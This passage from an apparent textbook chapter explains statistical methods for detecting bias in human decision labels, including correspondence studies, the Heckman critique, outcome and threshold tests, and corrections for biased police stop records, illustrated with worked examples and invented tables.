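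Wrong labels were much harder to detect in chest X-rays. The researchers took 20% of the scans that showed fluid around the lungs, relabelled them as clear, and trained a larger network. They computed M for only its last layer to keep the calculation manageable. Wrong labels still tended to have higher scores, but many correct ones scored high too. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training examples had wrong labels. That is more than the average expected by chance, but ten examples are too few to prove much.

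### Errors that form a pattern

Both experiments used random errors in the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Errors from prejudiced decisions are rarely random or confined to the training labels. For example, a company's files might contain 100 well-qualified women with similar CVs, all of whom the recruiters should have invited to interview. A program that searches for label errors and has access to gender, or can infer it, learns how recruiters usually treated such women and flags the exceptions.

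| Women wrongly rejected | What the program learns to expect | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | Invite | The 10 wrong rejections |
| 60 of 100 | Reject | The 40 correct invitations |
| 100 of 100 | Reject | Nothing |

In the second row, "correcting" the flagged labels would make a company's data more discriminatory. Influence scores have a similar weakness if the test labels come from the same recruiters, because high scores can then go to the examples that taught the model to recommend good applicants the recruiters rejected.

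In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) observed this weakening in an experiment with outlines of 30,000 faces. They shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women. Confident learning worked well when only some of the women's outlines were wrong. Its estimated error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 9.3% when a quarter were wrong and 15.0% when half were, while the men's rate stayed near 3%. When all the women's outlines were wrong, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw women's faces too small.

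Ordinary accuracy tests were misleading too. As the share of altered outlines rose from half to three-quarters, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones.

A partial remedy is to use one group's labels as the standard for everyone. Parikh and colleagues tested this with all the women's outlines altered. They trained a model to recognise the two styles of outline and then apply the men's style to every face. The true gap fell from 21.0 points to 8.9. When the program chose the reference group itself, based on its early training errors, the gap fell only to 16.1. The equivalent for a hiring file would be to train the search program on men's records and apply it to women's. This assumes that the men's labels are sound and that the same qualifications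 predict good work in both groups. The label repair in the age-discrimination experiment was better supported because its résumés were comparable.

### When the second measure is biased too

An imperfect second measure is still useful if the investigator knows the direction of its error. The count of chronic conditions in the health study depends on doctors diagnosing them, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94 for white patients. Missed diagnoses would make Black patients look healthier, so the real gap in illness was probably larger than the measured one. Missed diagnoses could explain the whole gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions only if doctors missed about 21% of white patients' conditions and none of Black patients'. The laboratory results also support the finding, because a blood test does not depend on a doctor's opinion, although someone has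 to order it.

When the direction of the error is unknown, it helps to find another measure with different faults. Police records leave out crimes that nobody reported. Victim surveys can include some of these, but they rely on what victims remember and are willing to tell. Fogliato and colleagues note that the racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix in arrest data. This match is reassuring about the overall totals, but it doesn't show that police arrest similar offenders at the same rate in every town. Agreement is much weaker evidence when two measures share a cause. At the warehouse company, ratings and promotions might agree perfectly because the same managers decide both.

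If every existing measure is doubtful, the company could pay trained assessors to observe a random sample of its supervisors without seeing the supervisors' ratings. Some outcomes, such as unreported crime, can't be measured even in a sample. In those cases, the investigator can report how the results change under different assumptions about them, and the developer can at least name the score after what it predicts. A judge who reads "chance of another arrest" has more reason to ask about local policing than one who reads "risk to the public".

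## Testing human decision-makers by experiment

When a label is a human decision, such as a recruiter's "invite" or a loan officer's "approve", investigators can check it for bias by testing the people who decide. These tests aim to measure direct discrimination, which is treating people differently because of their group membership when everything else the decision-maker sees is equal. Real applicants always differ in other ways too, so researchers invent applicants who differ only in group membership.

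Early studies sent trained actors to job interviews. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, recounts a criticism by the economists Heckman and Siegelman. In one prominent set of studies, the trainers told the actors how pervasive discrimination was, which may have led the actors to behave in ways that produced the expected result. Correspondence studies avoid this problem by sending only written applications.

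### How a correspondence study works

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. This is the study that Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison for repeated rejections. It ran from October 2019 to April 2021, and its procedure is a good template:

1. Choose the jobs. The researchers aimed for 125 vacancies per firm, each in a different county, so that no single manager would dominate a firm's result.
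2. Build the applications. Each invented applicant had a local high school, two or three relevant jobs with nearby employers and, half the time, a two-year college degree.
3. Signal the group. The researchers used first names for which more than 90% of the people with that name were of one race.
4. Randomise. Each job was due to receive four pairs of applications, and chance decided which member of a pair got the Black name. Software drew the other details independently of race, so they balanced out over thousands of applications.
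5. Avoid suspicion. The pairs went out a day or two apart, and no two applicants to the same firm shared a name, phone number or email address.
6. Count the responses. Any call, email or text within 30 days counted as a contact.
7. Estimate the gap and its error.

To illustrate the last step, suppose 500 employers each receive one application from a man and one from a woman.

| Employer's response | Number of employers |
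|---|---|
| Called both | 60 |
| Called only the man | 55 |
| Called only the woman | 30 |
| Called neither | 355 |

The callback rates are 115/500 = 23% for men and 90/500 = 18% for women, a gap of 5 percentage points. With b and c for the numbers who called only the man and only the woman, and n for the number of employers, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(85 − 25²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.018.

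The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points. Treating the men and women as two unrelated samples would give an interval from 0 to 10. Pairing narrows the interval because both applicants in a pair applied to the same employer, so differences in how readily employers respond cancel out.

The study measures an average across employers, and two applications are too few to show that any one employer discriminated. The table therefore does not show that 55 employers discriminated against women. Thirty employers called only the woman, and many of these one-sided responses probably resulted from chance or some detail of the résumés.

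In Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points with a standard error of 0.17. The contact rate for white applicants was about 9% higher, compared with typically 36% higher in other recent US studies. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate less. The gap in percentage points was close to that in other recent studies, but it was proportionally smaller because employers contacted about a quarter of all applicants.

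These figures cover a firm's whole screening process, including any software. The gaps varied little between the outside companies that ran the firms' hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between firms.

### Which firms discriminate

An average gap of 2.1 points could mean that every firm discriminates a little or that a few discriminate a lot. Discrimination in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Men and women in the experiment had nearly identical contact rates, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation between firms of 2.7 points.

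To find that spread, the researchers had to remove chance error, which makes estimated gaps vary more than true ones. Apart from a small adjustment for the number of firms, they used

variance of true gaps = variance of estimated gaps − average squared standard error.

For example, if the estimated gaps had a standard deviation of 2.8 points and each had a standard error of 2.1, the standard deviation of the true gaps would be √(2.8² − 2.1²), or about 1.9 points. The study's actual result for race was also 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap.

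Naming the firms responsible is harder. In 108 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five firms would fail by chance even if none discriminated. Kline and colleagues therefore limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the firms they flagged. For a firm whose test has a p-value of p, they calculated

q = p × π₀ / F(p),

where π₀ is the share of firms that do not discriminate and F(p) is the share of all firms with a p-value of p or lower. Flagging every firm with a q of 0.05 or less should keep mistakes to 5% of the list.

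Nobody knows π₀, but the high p-values put a limit on it. Firms that do not discriminate should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45% of them should be above 0.55. If none of the 108 firms discriminated, that would be about 48.6 firms. Only 19 were above 0.55, so π₀ is at most about 19/48.6 = 0.39. The last firm to make the list had a p-value of 0.0257 and ranked 23rd, which gives

q = 0.0257 × 0.39 / (23/108) ≈ 0.047.

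The list therefore has 23 firms, about one of which was probably included by mistake. This test looked only for discrimination against Black applicants, and a test for discrimination in either direction flagged only eight firms. The narrower test is reasonable because the data showed no sign that any firm favoured Black applicants.

The 23 firms accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They included six of the eight car dealers and car-service companies. Across all 108 firms, gaps were much smaller where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, so how a firm organises recruitment may matter.

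*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) later named and graded 97 of the firms. White applicants' advantage averaged 24% at firms with the worst grade and 3% at firms with the best. The researchers graded cautiously and expect to have put only 3.9% of pairs of firms in the wrong order. They say a bad grade is not a finding that a firm broke the law.

The same reasoning applies inside one organisation. If 4 of a company's 20 recruiters have a 10-point gap and the rest have none, the average gap is only 2 points. A developer who could identify those four could leave their decisions out of the training data, but identifying them takes many test cases. The 23 firms each received up to 1,000 applications, and their estimated gaps still had standard errors of 1.4 to 2.5 points. For a recruiter who rated 100 test files, the standard error would be around 9 points.

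If resources are limited, the company should start testing where recruiters rely most on personal judgement. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36,880 applications from fictitious recent graduates. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below white men's in management jobs, but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative support. In jobs where employers could screen applicants by checkable criteria, adding a relevant internship or programming and data skills to a résumé narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by about 4 points, enough to close it. The same credentials did not narrow the gap in jobs that relied on judgement. The researchers randomly assigned the credentials but not the type of job, so other differences between jobs may explain part of the contrast.

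### Testing an organisation's own staff

A company that plans to use its recruiters' decisions as labels can have people re-rate old files, with names and other signs of group membership removed from a random half. Comparing the ratings of the two halves is better than comparing blind ratings with the original decisions, because the new raters may be stricter than the recruiters or work under different rules. In this invented example, the warehouse company re-rates 800 old applications.

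| | Men invited | Women invited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 180 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 15 points |
| Re-rated with names | 86 of 200 | 62 of 200 | 12 points |
| Re-rated without names | 84 of 200 | 78 of 200 | 3 points |

The names appear to add 9 points to the gap (12 − 3), whereas a comparison with the original decisions would have put the figure at 12. But the 9-point estimate has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so 800 files are too few to rule out chance. The company could re-rate more files, or have different raters rate the two versions of each file, so that each application is compared with itself.

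Blinding fails to the extent that hobbies, languages or career gaps reveal an applicant's group. It also can't remove bias already in the file, such as prejudice in an interviewer's notes.

Some decisions have to be tested with hypothetical cases instead. For example, prosecutors can be asked to read invented arrest files, since an investigator cannot send an invented defendant to court. The investigator writes borderline cases, where group membership could change the decision, and makes two versions of each. Every participant gets a random mix of versions and never sees the same case twice. Names used to signal group membership need testing beforehand. For *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, 100 people in the United States guessed the race and sex suggested by 31 names, and the researchers kept 24 that at least 80% had guessed correctly. Participants know they are in a test and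 that nothing depends on their answers, so finding a gap between versions is more informative than finding none.

The investigator also has to decide which other facts to hold fixed, which is another form of choosing the reference qualification. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) gives the example of a file that records an arrested person's race, place of arrest and prior record. If the Black and white people in the files have the same places and records, the experiment measures the response to race alone, which corresponds to direct discrimination. If places and records vary with race as they do in life, it measures the response to race together with what usually accompanies it. Leavitt shows that both are valid causal effects and that one randomised experiment can estimate either. The choice can change the conclusion. In data from a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed no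 preference for Hispanic candidates on the first measure but did show one on the second.

### Why agreement between raters is not enough

Companies often check labels by having two people rate the same files. For example, two recruiters might each read the same 200 applications from equally qualified men and women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Both invite | 58 | 28 |
| Both reject | 38 | 68 |
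| They disagree | 4 | 4 |

They agree on 192 of the 200 files, or 96%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, adjusts this for agreement by chance. If each recruiter invites 60 men and 30 women, or 45% of all applicants, they would agree by chance on 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of files, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.92.

Two recruiters can have an agreement score of 0.92, which most textbooks would call excellent on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though both invite men twice as often as equally qualified women. In that case, they agree because they share a double standard. Training recruiters to agree more closely could also spread one person's bias to the rest.

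Rater agreement is still worth measuring, separately for each group. If recruiters agree on 95% of men's files but only 75% of women's, the labels on women's files are less reliable. Having several people rate the same files can also reveal a recruiter whose gap between men's and women's ratings is much larger than everyone else's, though it can't detect a bias they all share.

### Do employers respond to race or to class?

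A name can suggest a person's class as well as their race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* reports five surveys in which Americans tended to assume that people with names typical of Black and Hispanic Americans had less education and lower incomes. Some names also signal race more clearly than others. Gaddis (2017) found in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more commonly choose names like Jalen and Nia.

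In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. They found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each race and sex. Family background varies among these names, so employers who cared about class should have treated them differently, but the researchers found no significant differences. This suggests that employers were not responding to class, though they might associate all distinctively Black names with poverty.

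Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing names more carefully. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides names already tested for such associations, and *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics.

The objection matters less to someone checking labels for bias. If recruiters reject people with Black names because they assume those people are poor, the labels are still biased against them. However, the measured gap may not be the same size for Black applicants whose names don't reveal their race.

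### The Heckman critique

Heckman and Siegelman raised a deeper problem in 1993, now usually called the Heckman critique. Even with identical résumés and an unprejudiced employer, a correspondence study can find a gap in callbacks if the qualities a résumé leaves out vary more in one group than in the other. An employer reading a weak résumé will call only if the applicant might have exceptional hidden strengths, which are more common in the more variable group. With a strong résumé, the employer worries about hidden weaknesses, which are also more common in that group.

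In Neumark's version of the argument, the chance of a callback is

Φ[(x + γ − c) / σ],

where x is the quality of the résumé, c is the employer's threshold, σ is the spread of the unseen qualities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The penalty for being Black, γ, is negative if employers discriminate against Black applicants and is zero for white applicants. In this invented example γ is zero for everyone, but σ is 1.25 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants.

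| | Weak résumé (x − c = −1) | Strong résumé (x − c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants called | Φ(−0.8) = 21% | Φ(0.8) = 79% |
| Black applicants called | Φ(−1.0) = 16% | Φ(1.0) = 84% |

A study that used only weak résumés would find discrimination against Black applicants, and one that used only strong résumés would find discrimination in their favor. Neumark's correction requires both kinds of résumé. Between the weak and the strong résumé, the number inside Φ rises by 1.6 for white applicants and 2.0 for Black applicants, so the spread for Black applicants must be 1.6/2.0 = 0.8 times the spread for white applicants. Multiplying the values for Black applicants, −1.0 and 1.0, by 0.8 gives −0.8 and 0.8, the same as for white applicants, so the apparent discrimination disappears.

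The correction assumes that a better résumé raises an employer's opinion of both groups equally. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Under Neumark's method, this would imply a wider spread among Black applicants. It could also mean that employers gave Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which is discrimination. A study that varies several qualifications can partly check this, because a difference in spread should shrink the effect of every qualification by the same proportion.

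Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten studies with suitable data. The housing results held up, but just over half of the hiring estimates fell to near zero, became statistically insignificant or changed sign. This is not evidence that half the discrimination did not exist, because an estimate can become insignificant when the correction makes it less precise, but it does weaken the case for treating any single hiring study's estimate as exact.

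Neumark does not count a gap caused only by unequal spread as discrimination. On the definition used here, an employer who calls back only one of two applicants with matching résumés because of a belief about their groups is discriminating directly, whether the belief concerns the average or the spread. The critique still matters because the size and direction of the gap depend on the quality of the test résumés. An investigator checking labels should therefore give the test résumés the same range of qualifications as the real applicant pool.

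### Detection, ethics and what the experiment leaves out

Employers who realise that an application is fake may ignore it or take care to treat everyone alike, and either would usually shrink the gap. The 24% contact rate in Kline and colleagues' study, nearly three times the rate in Bertrand and Mullainathan's, suggests that most employers found the applicants believable.

Sending fake job applications deceives recruiters who haven't agreed to take part and wastes their time. A fake applicant could also take a real one's place in the queue for an interview. Defenders of the method usually argue that asking permission would spoil the test and that a few unanswered calls take up little of an employer's time. A company testing its own staff can be more open and announce that some files will be tests, without saying which.

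The law on outside testers is unsettled. Neumark wrote in 2012 that US courts allow organisations to bring claims based on such tests, but Kline and colleagues called testers' legal standing unresolved in 2022. New York City's human rights commission has a mandate to test employers and landlords.

A correspondence study also measures only the first response, so it can miss discrimination that begins at the interview. It can miss discrimination that affects only applicants with better or worse qualifications than the invented ones. Because it makes applicants equal by design, it leaves out any disadvantage that real applicants carry from earlier decisions. Iterated audits try to fill this gap by following applicants through more than one stage.

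Timing may be the biggest limitation of using experiments to check old labels, because an experiment tests current decision-makers under current rules. The invented bank's files go back to 2012, when its officers still used a list of risk areas, and some of those officers have since left. If its current officers treat matched applicants equally, that is weak evidence about earlier decisions.

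## Testing past decisions from the records

The bank still has its former officers' decisions on file and knows which approved borrowers repaid. Investigators can use those records to test for bias in two ways. A benchmark test compares how often each group received a favourable decision, often after adjusting for other facts. An outcome test compares later outcomes, such as repayment, among the people selected from each group. Either test can give a wrong result, but they fail in different circumstances, so it helps to run both.

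### Approval rates and missing facts

Suppose the bank approved 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The officers may have favoured the first group, or they may have seen something that the file omits, such as a letter from an employer. An investigator usually can't rule this out, but can calculate how much the groups would have to differ in the missing fact to explain the gap. If officers approved 80% of applicants with a letter and 20% of those without, whatever their group, letters would explain the whole 20-point gap only if two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second had them. A former loan officer may know whether so large a difference is believable. Adjusting for more columns also helps, as long as they are not bad controls, meaning columns that earlier discrimination has shaped.

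For some decisions, it is unclear whom to count. A bank knows who applied, but the police keep no list of the drivers they could have stopped. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) lists substitutes for such a list that researchers have tried, including local residents, licensed drivers and drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes. Other researchers have looked at stops made at night, when officers can't easily see a driver's race.

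### Repayment rates and infra-marginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to get around the problem of missing facts. He argued that if a bank treats everyone alike, borrowers from a group that is less creditworthy on average should still repay as often as other borrowers. If they repay more often, the bank has probably accepted only exceptional applicants from that group. An investigator needs to know only each borrower's group and whether they repaid.

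Becker's argument works for applicants who only just qualified. But the repayment rate in the records is an average over all borrowers, including those far above the threshold, and it can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. Statisticians call this flaw infra-marginality. Gaebler and Goel (2025) illustrate it in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* with a bank that lends to anyone who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers from the other 64%, because more of the first group's applicants are well above the threshold. An outcome test would wrongly indicate that the bank had held the first group to a higher standard.

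In a simpler example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police officers can tell which chance applies to each driver, and they search anyone with at least a 10% chance. Their searches therefore succeed 75% of the time with white drivers and 50% of the time with Black drivers. The officers apply the same threshold to everyone, but the lower success rate for Black drivers makes it look as though they are searched on weaker evidence.

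An outcome test also needs fairly recorded outcomes. If the bank's branch managers gave customers they knew socially extra time to repay, the group those customers belonged to would appear to repay more often. The test would then suggest that the bank had been too strict with a group it had favoured.

### Estimating the bar itself

Simoiu and colleagues tried to avoid infra-marginality with what they call the threshold test, which estimates the bar for each group. (Where courts assign judges more or less at random, researchers can study people near the bar more directly.) The test starts from a simple model of a police search:

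1. An officer stops a driver and judges the chance, p, that the driver has contraband. For drivers of race r in police department d, these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Its average is φ, and λ controls how tightly the chances cluster around it.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the bar for that race in that department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

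Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (φ, λ and t), but the records give only two numbers, the search rate and the success rate. Different bars can therefore fit the same records. In a hypothetical example, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The first group could be facing the lower bar, at 30% compared with 35% for the second, but the same figures also fit a lower bar for the second group, at 25% compared with 30% for the first.

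To narrow the possibilities, the researchers assume that φ and λ each combine one part that depends on race with another that depends on the department:

φ(r, d) = logit⁻¹(φ(r) + φ(d)) and λ(r, d) = exp(λ(r) + λ(d)),

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For four racial groups and 100 departments, this cuts the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, and the records supply 800 numbers. The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

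| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Both simple tests indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments, but their results conflicted in 42. By contrast, the threshold test estimated lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

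In Raleigh, for example, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. Judged by success rates alone, the officers seemed to be biased against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, and white drivers when it was at least 9%. Under the test's model, more of the Black drivers were obvious suspects, which raised the success rate for searches of Black drivers. The records offer some support for this, since stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband.

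The racial gap remained when the researchers kept only searches that legally required stronger evidence, and when they let the bar vary randomly from stop to stop in simulated data. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the estimated bars barely differed between days, as expected. These checks are reassuring, but they can't confirm that the distributions have the assumed shape. Goel, who helped develop the test, later wrote with Gaebler that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. The North Carolina records also omit the suspected offence. If officers had a lower bar for more serious contraband and suspected it more often in Black drivers, that could appear in the test as a racial double standard.

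### Comparing people at equal risk

Jung and colleagues used risk-adjusted comparison to study New York police stops. This method needs more detailed records but no assumption about the shape of a distribution. At the bank, it would mean comparing the groups' approval rates among applicants with the same estimated chance of repaying.

Suppose officers approve 70% of applicants from the north of town and 40% from the south, regardless of group. The north is home to 80% of the first group's applicants and 20% of the second group's. The groups' approval rates are therefore 64% and 46%, but an ordinary adjustment for address would reduce the 18-point gap to zero. If northerners and southerners are equally likely to repay, the risk-adjusted gap is still 18 points, because address doesn't help predict repayment. If southerners repay less often, adjusting for risk will remove some of the gap.

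The comparison is weakest for people the bank refused, because the model estimates their repayment from borrowers with similar files. If officers also relied on employers' letters that predict repayment but are missing from the files, the comparison has the same fault as a benchmark test.

### Running both simple tests together

Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test requires only the loan approval and repayment rates for each group. If one group's applicants were approved less often than another's, and those who were approved repaid more often, the test indicates that the first group was held to a higher standard. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

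The proof begins with a model of the decision. Let X be everything the officer knows about an applicant, including their group, and let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay. The applicant's chance of repaying is

R = P(Y = 1 | X),

and the officer approves a member of group a if R is at least t(a). Discrimination here means that t(0) and t(1) differ. Gaebler and Goel also prove a version for less consistent officers, who only become more likely to approve as R rises.

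The test depends on the monotone likelihood ratio property. As the chance of repaying, r, increases, group 1's share of the applicants with that chance must either keep rising or keep falling. Equivalently, if f₁(r) and f₀(r) describe how common each chance r is in the two groups, the ratio f₁(r)/f₀(r) must only rise or only fall as r increases. This is plausible when officers find it about equally hard to tell good risks from bad ones in both groups.

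Under this condition, one group is stronger throughout. At any bar applied to both groups, at least as large a share of its applicants qualify, and those who qualify repay at least as often. Now suppose officers did not hold group 1 to a higher bar than group 0.

- If group 1 is the stronger group, its approval rate would be at least as high as group 0's under the same bar, and a lower bar could only raise it. The benchmark test cannot wrongly suggest discrimination against group 1.
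- If group 1 is the weaker group, its borrowers would repay no more often than group 0's under the same bar. A lower bar would let in riskier people and could only reduce their repayment rate. The outcome test cannot wrongly suggest discrimination against group 1.

At least one of the two tests must therefore be right, although the investigator doesn't know which. If both indicate that group 1 faced a higher bar, that conclusion must be correct.

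Here are two invented sets of results for the bank.

| | First group | Second group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: approved | 60% | 40% | |
| Case 1: repaid | 85% | 92% | Second group faced a higher bar |
| Case 2: approved | 60% | 70% | |
| Case 2: repaid | 85% | 92% | Inconclusive |

In case 1, officers approved fewer people from the second group, and those they approved were better borrowers. In case 2, the approval rates suggest a higher bar for the first group, but the repayment rates suggest a higher bar for the second. A group with stronger applicants can get more loans and repay more often whether it faces the same bar as the other group or a somewhat higher one.

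The sizes of the gaps, which the test ignores, sometimes add information. Suppose case 2 involved 100 applicants from each group, all facing the same bar. Officers refused 30 people from the second group and 40 from the first, so the condition implies that at every level above the bar the second group has at least three-quarters as many people as the first. Three-quarters of the first group's 60 borrowers is 45, so 45 of the second group's 70 borrowers match them and repay at the same 85% rate. Even if the other 25 all repaid, the second group's rate would be (45 × 0.85 + 25)/70, or about 90%. A true rate of 92% would therefore mean that the second group faced a higher bar. But this conclusion requires the condition to hold exactly, and it would take thousands of loans to tell 92% from 90%.

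Chance matters in case 1 as well, so the investigator needs convincing evidence of both the approval gap and the repayment gap. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the 7-point repayment gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 from each group, the standard error is over 6 points, and the investigator should not draw a conclusion even if the approval gap is clear.

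### When both tests are wrong

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, gives an example where the condition fails. A bank applies the same 50% threshold to everyone. It approves 50% of one group, and 62% of those approved repay. It approves 38% of the other group, and 67% of those approved repay. The robust test would wrongly report discrimination against the second group.

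These invented applicants would produce the same figures:

| Chance of repaying | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 62 |
| 38% | 50 | 0 |
| 62% | 50 | 0 |
| 67% | 0 | 38 |

The second group has all the worst risks and all the best ones, so its share falls and then rises. Its good and bad risks are also much easier to tell apart.

This could easily happen at the invented bank, where many recent immigrants have no credit record. Officers would have to treat most immigrants as middling risks, while they could sort long-standing residents into good and bad risks. If the approval standard were low enough for most middling risks to pass, residents would have a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. The robust test could then report discrimination against residents, even though the only difference was how much the officers knew about each group.

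Researchers disagree somewhat about how common such cases are, and Goel has co-written papers on both sides. The 2016 paper calls its example, in which the two simple tests agree but are wrong, "quite ordinary", partly because innocent people who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty ones, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. The 2025 paper calls the condition relatively mild in practice.

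The robust test is not designed to find one kind of direct discrimination, which a correspondence study could detect. If an officer correctly believes that one group repays less often and marks its members down for it, the officer is still applying a single bar, because R takes account of group membership. The test would not count this as discrimination. It does count cases where a bank underestimates a group by honest mistake, because the bank is then holding that group to a higher bar.

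### Checking the condition on real data

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in four domains:

- the risk that applicants to an online lender would default
- the risk of rearrest among defendants with COMPAS scores in a Florida county
- the risk that pedestrians stopped in New York were carrying a weapon
- the chance that law students would pass the bar exam

They divided people into ten bands by estimated risk and plotted one group's share of each band, comparing Black with white people and Hispanic with white people. The share generally rose or fell steadily across the bands in all four domains, with some small reversals.

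To test whether the reversals mattered, the researchers simulated decisions using the estimated risks and a wide range of thresholds for each group. When the robust test was conclusive, it was nearly always correct. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the simulated decision-makers had favoured. The robust test was inconclusive most often for the bar exam, where the groups' pass rates differed most. When the groups differ that much, only severe discrimination makes both gaps point the same way.

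This is useful evidence, but it depends on estimates. The researchers knew less about each person than the original decision-makers did, and they knew about repayment only for people who got loans. The bar exam data cover students who had entered law school, so they leave out applicants whom every school refused. If officers could assess one group more easily because of something the data don't record, these checks might not reveal it.

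### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel then applied their test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. Because a search is unwelcome, discrimination here means searching one group on weaker evidence than another. The test indicates discrimination when officers search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches.

By this measure, 33 of the 56 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. If chance alone had produced these patterns, about as many agencies would have seemed to discriminate against white people. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel find this implausible, partly because it conflicts with most earlier research.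 The conflict with earlier research is a weaker argument than their proof, since some of those studies also used outcome tests.

They could not check the condition on these records, because officers note many details only when they search someone. The missing details also make risk-adjusted comparison difficult. The New York data on pedestrians are the closest evidence that the condition holds, but most of the California stops involved vehicles. The test shows only the direction of a difference, so the counts of 33 and 32 do not show how much lower the bars were. It also covers only the decision to search people whom officers had already stopped.

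### Records that begin with a biased decision

Police records include only the people officers chose to stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if those stops were biased, comparing what happened to Black and white people after they were stopped can hide discrimination.

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents seen | 100 | 100 |
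| Stops in serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 24 | 20 |
| Minor incidents seen | 100 | 100 |
| Stops in minor incidents | 50 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 2 | 0 |
| Force per recorded stop | 26 of 150 (17%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Officers used force on 26 Black people and 20 white people in the same situations, but the records make it seem that they treat white people more harshly. The 50 minor stops lower the rate of force recorded for Black people, while the white people who would have lowered the white rate in the same way never entered the records.

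Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of recorded stops of Black people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Then

extra force per stop of a Black person = recorded gap + ρ × rate of force in stops of white people.

In the example, ρ is 50/150, so the result is −2.7 + (1/3 × 20) = 4 percentage points. Over 150 stops this is 6 uses of force, which matches the difference between 26 and 20. The correction assumes that officers meet both groups in similar circumstances, after adjusting for what the records contain. It also assumes that they record all uses of force and never stop a white person they would have let pass if that person were Black.

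The researchers used this approach to re-examine an influential study of police force by the economist Roland Fryer, based on about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013. They couldn't estimate ρ from the records, so they took it from earlier work. One study, which compared stops with previous arrests, implied a ρ of 0.32 for Black people. Another found evidence of the suspected crime in 3.8% of stops of white people and 2.5% of similar stops of Black people, which implies that ρ is at least 1 − 2.5/3.8, or about 0.34.

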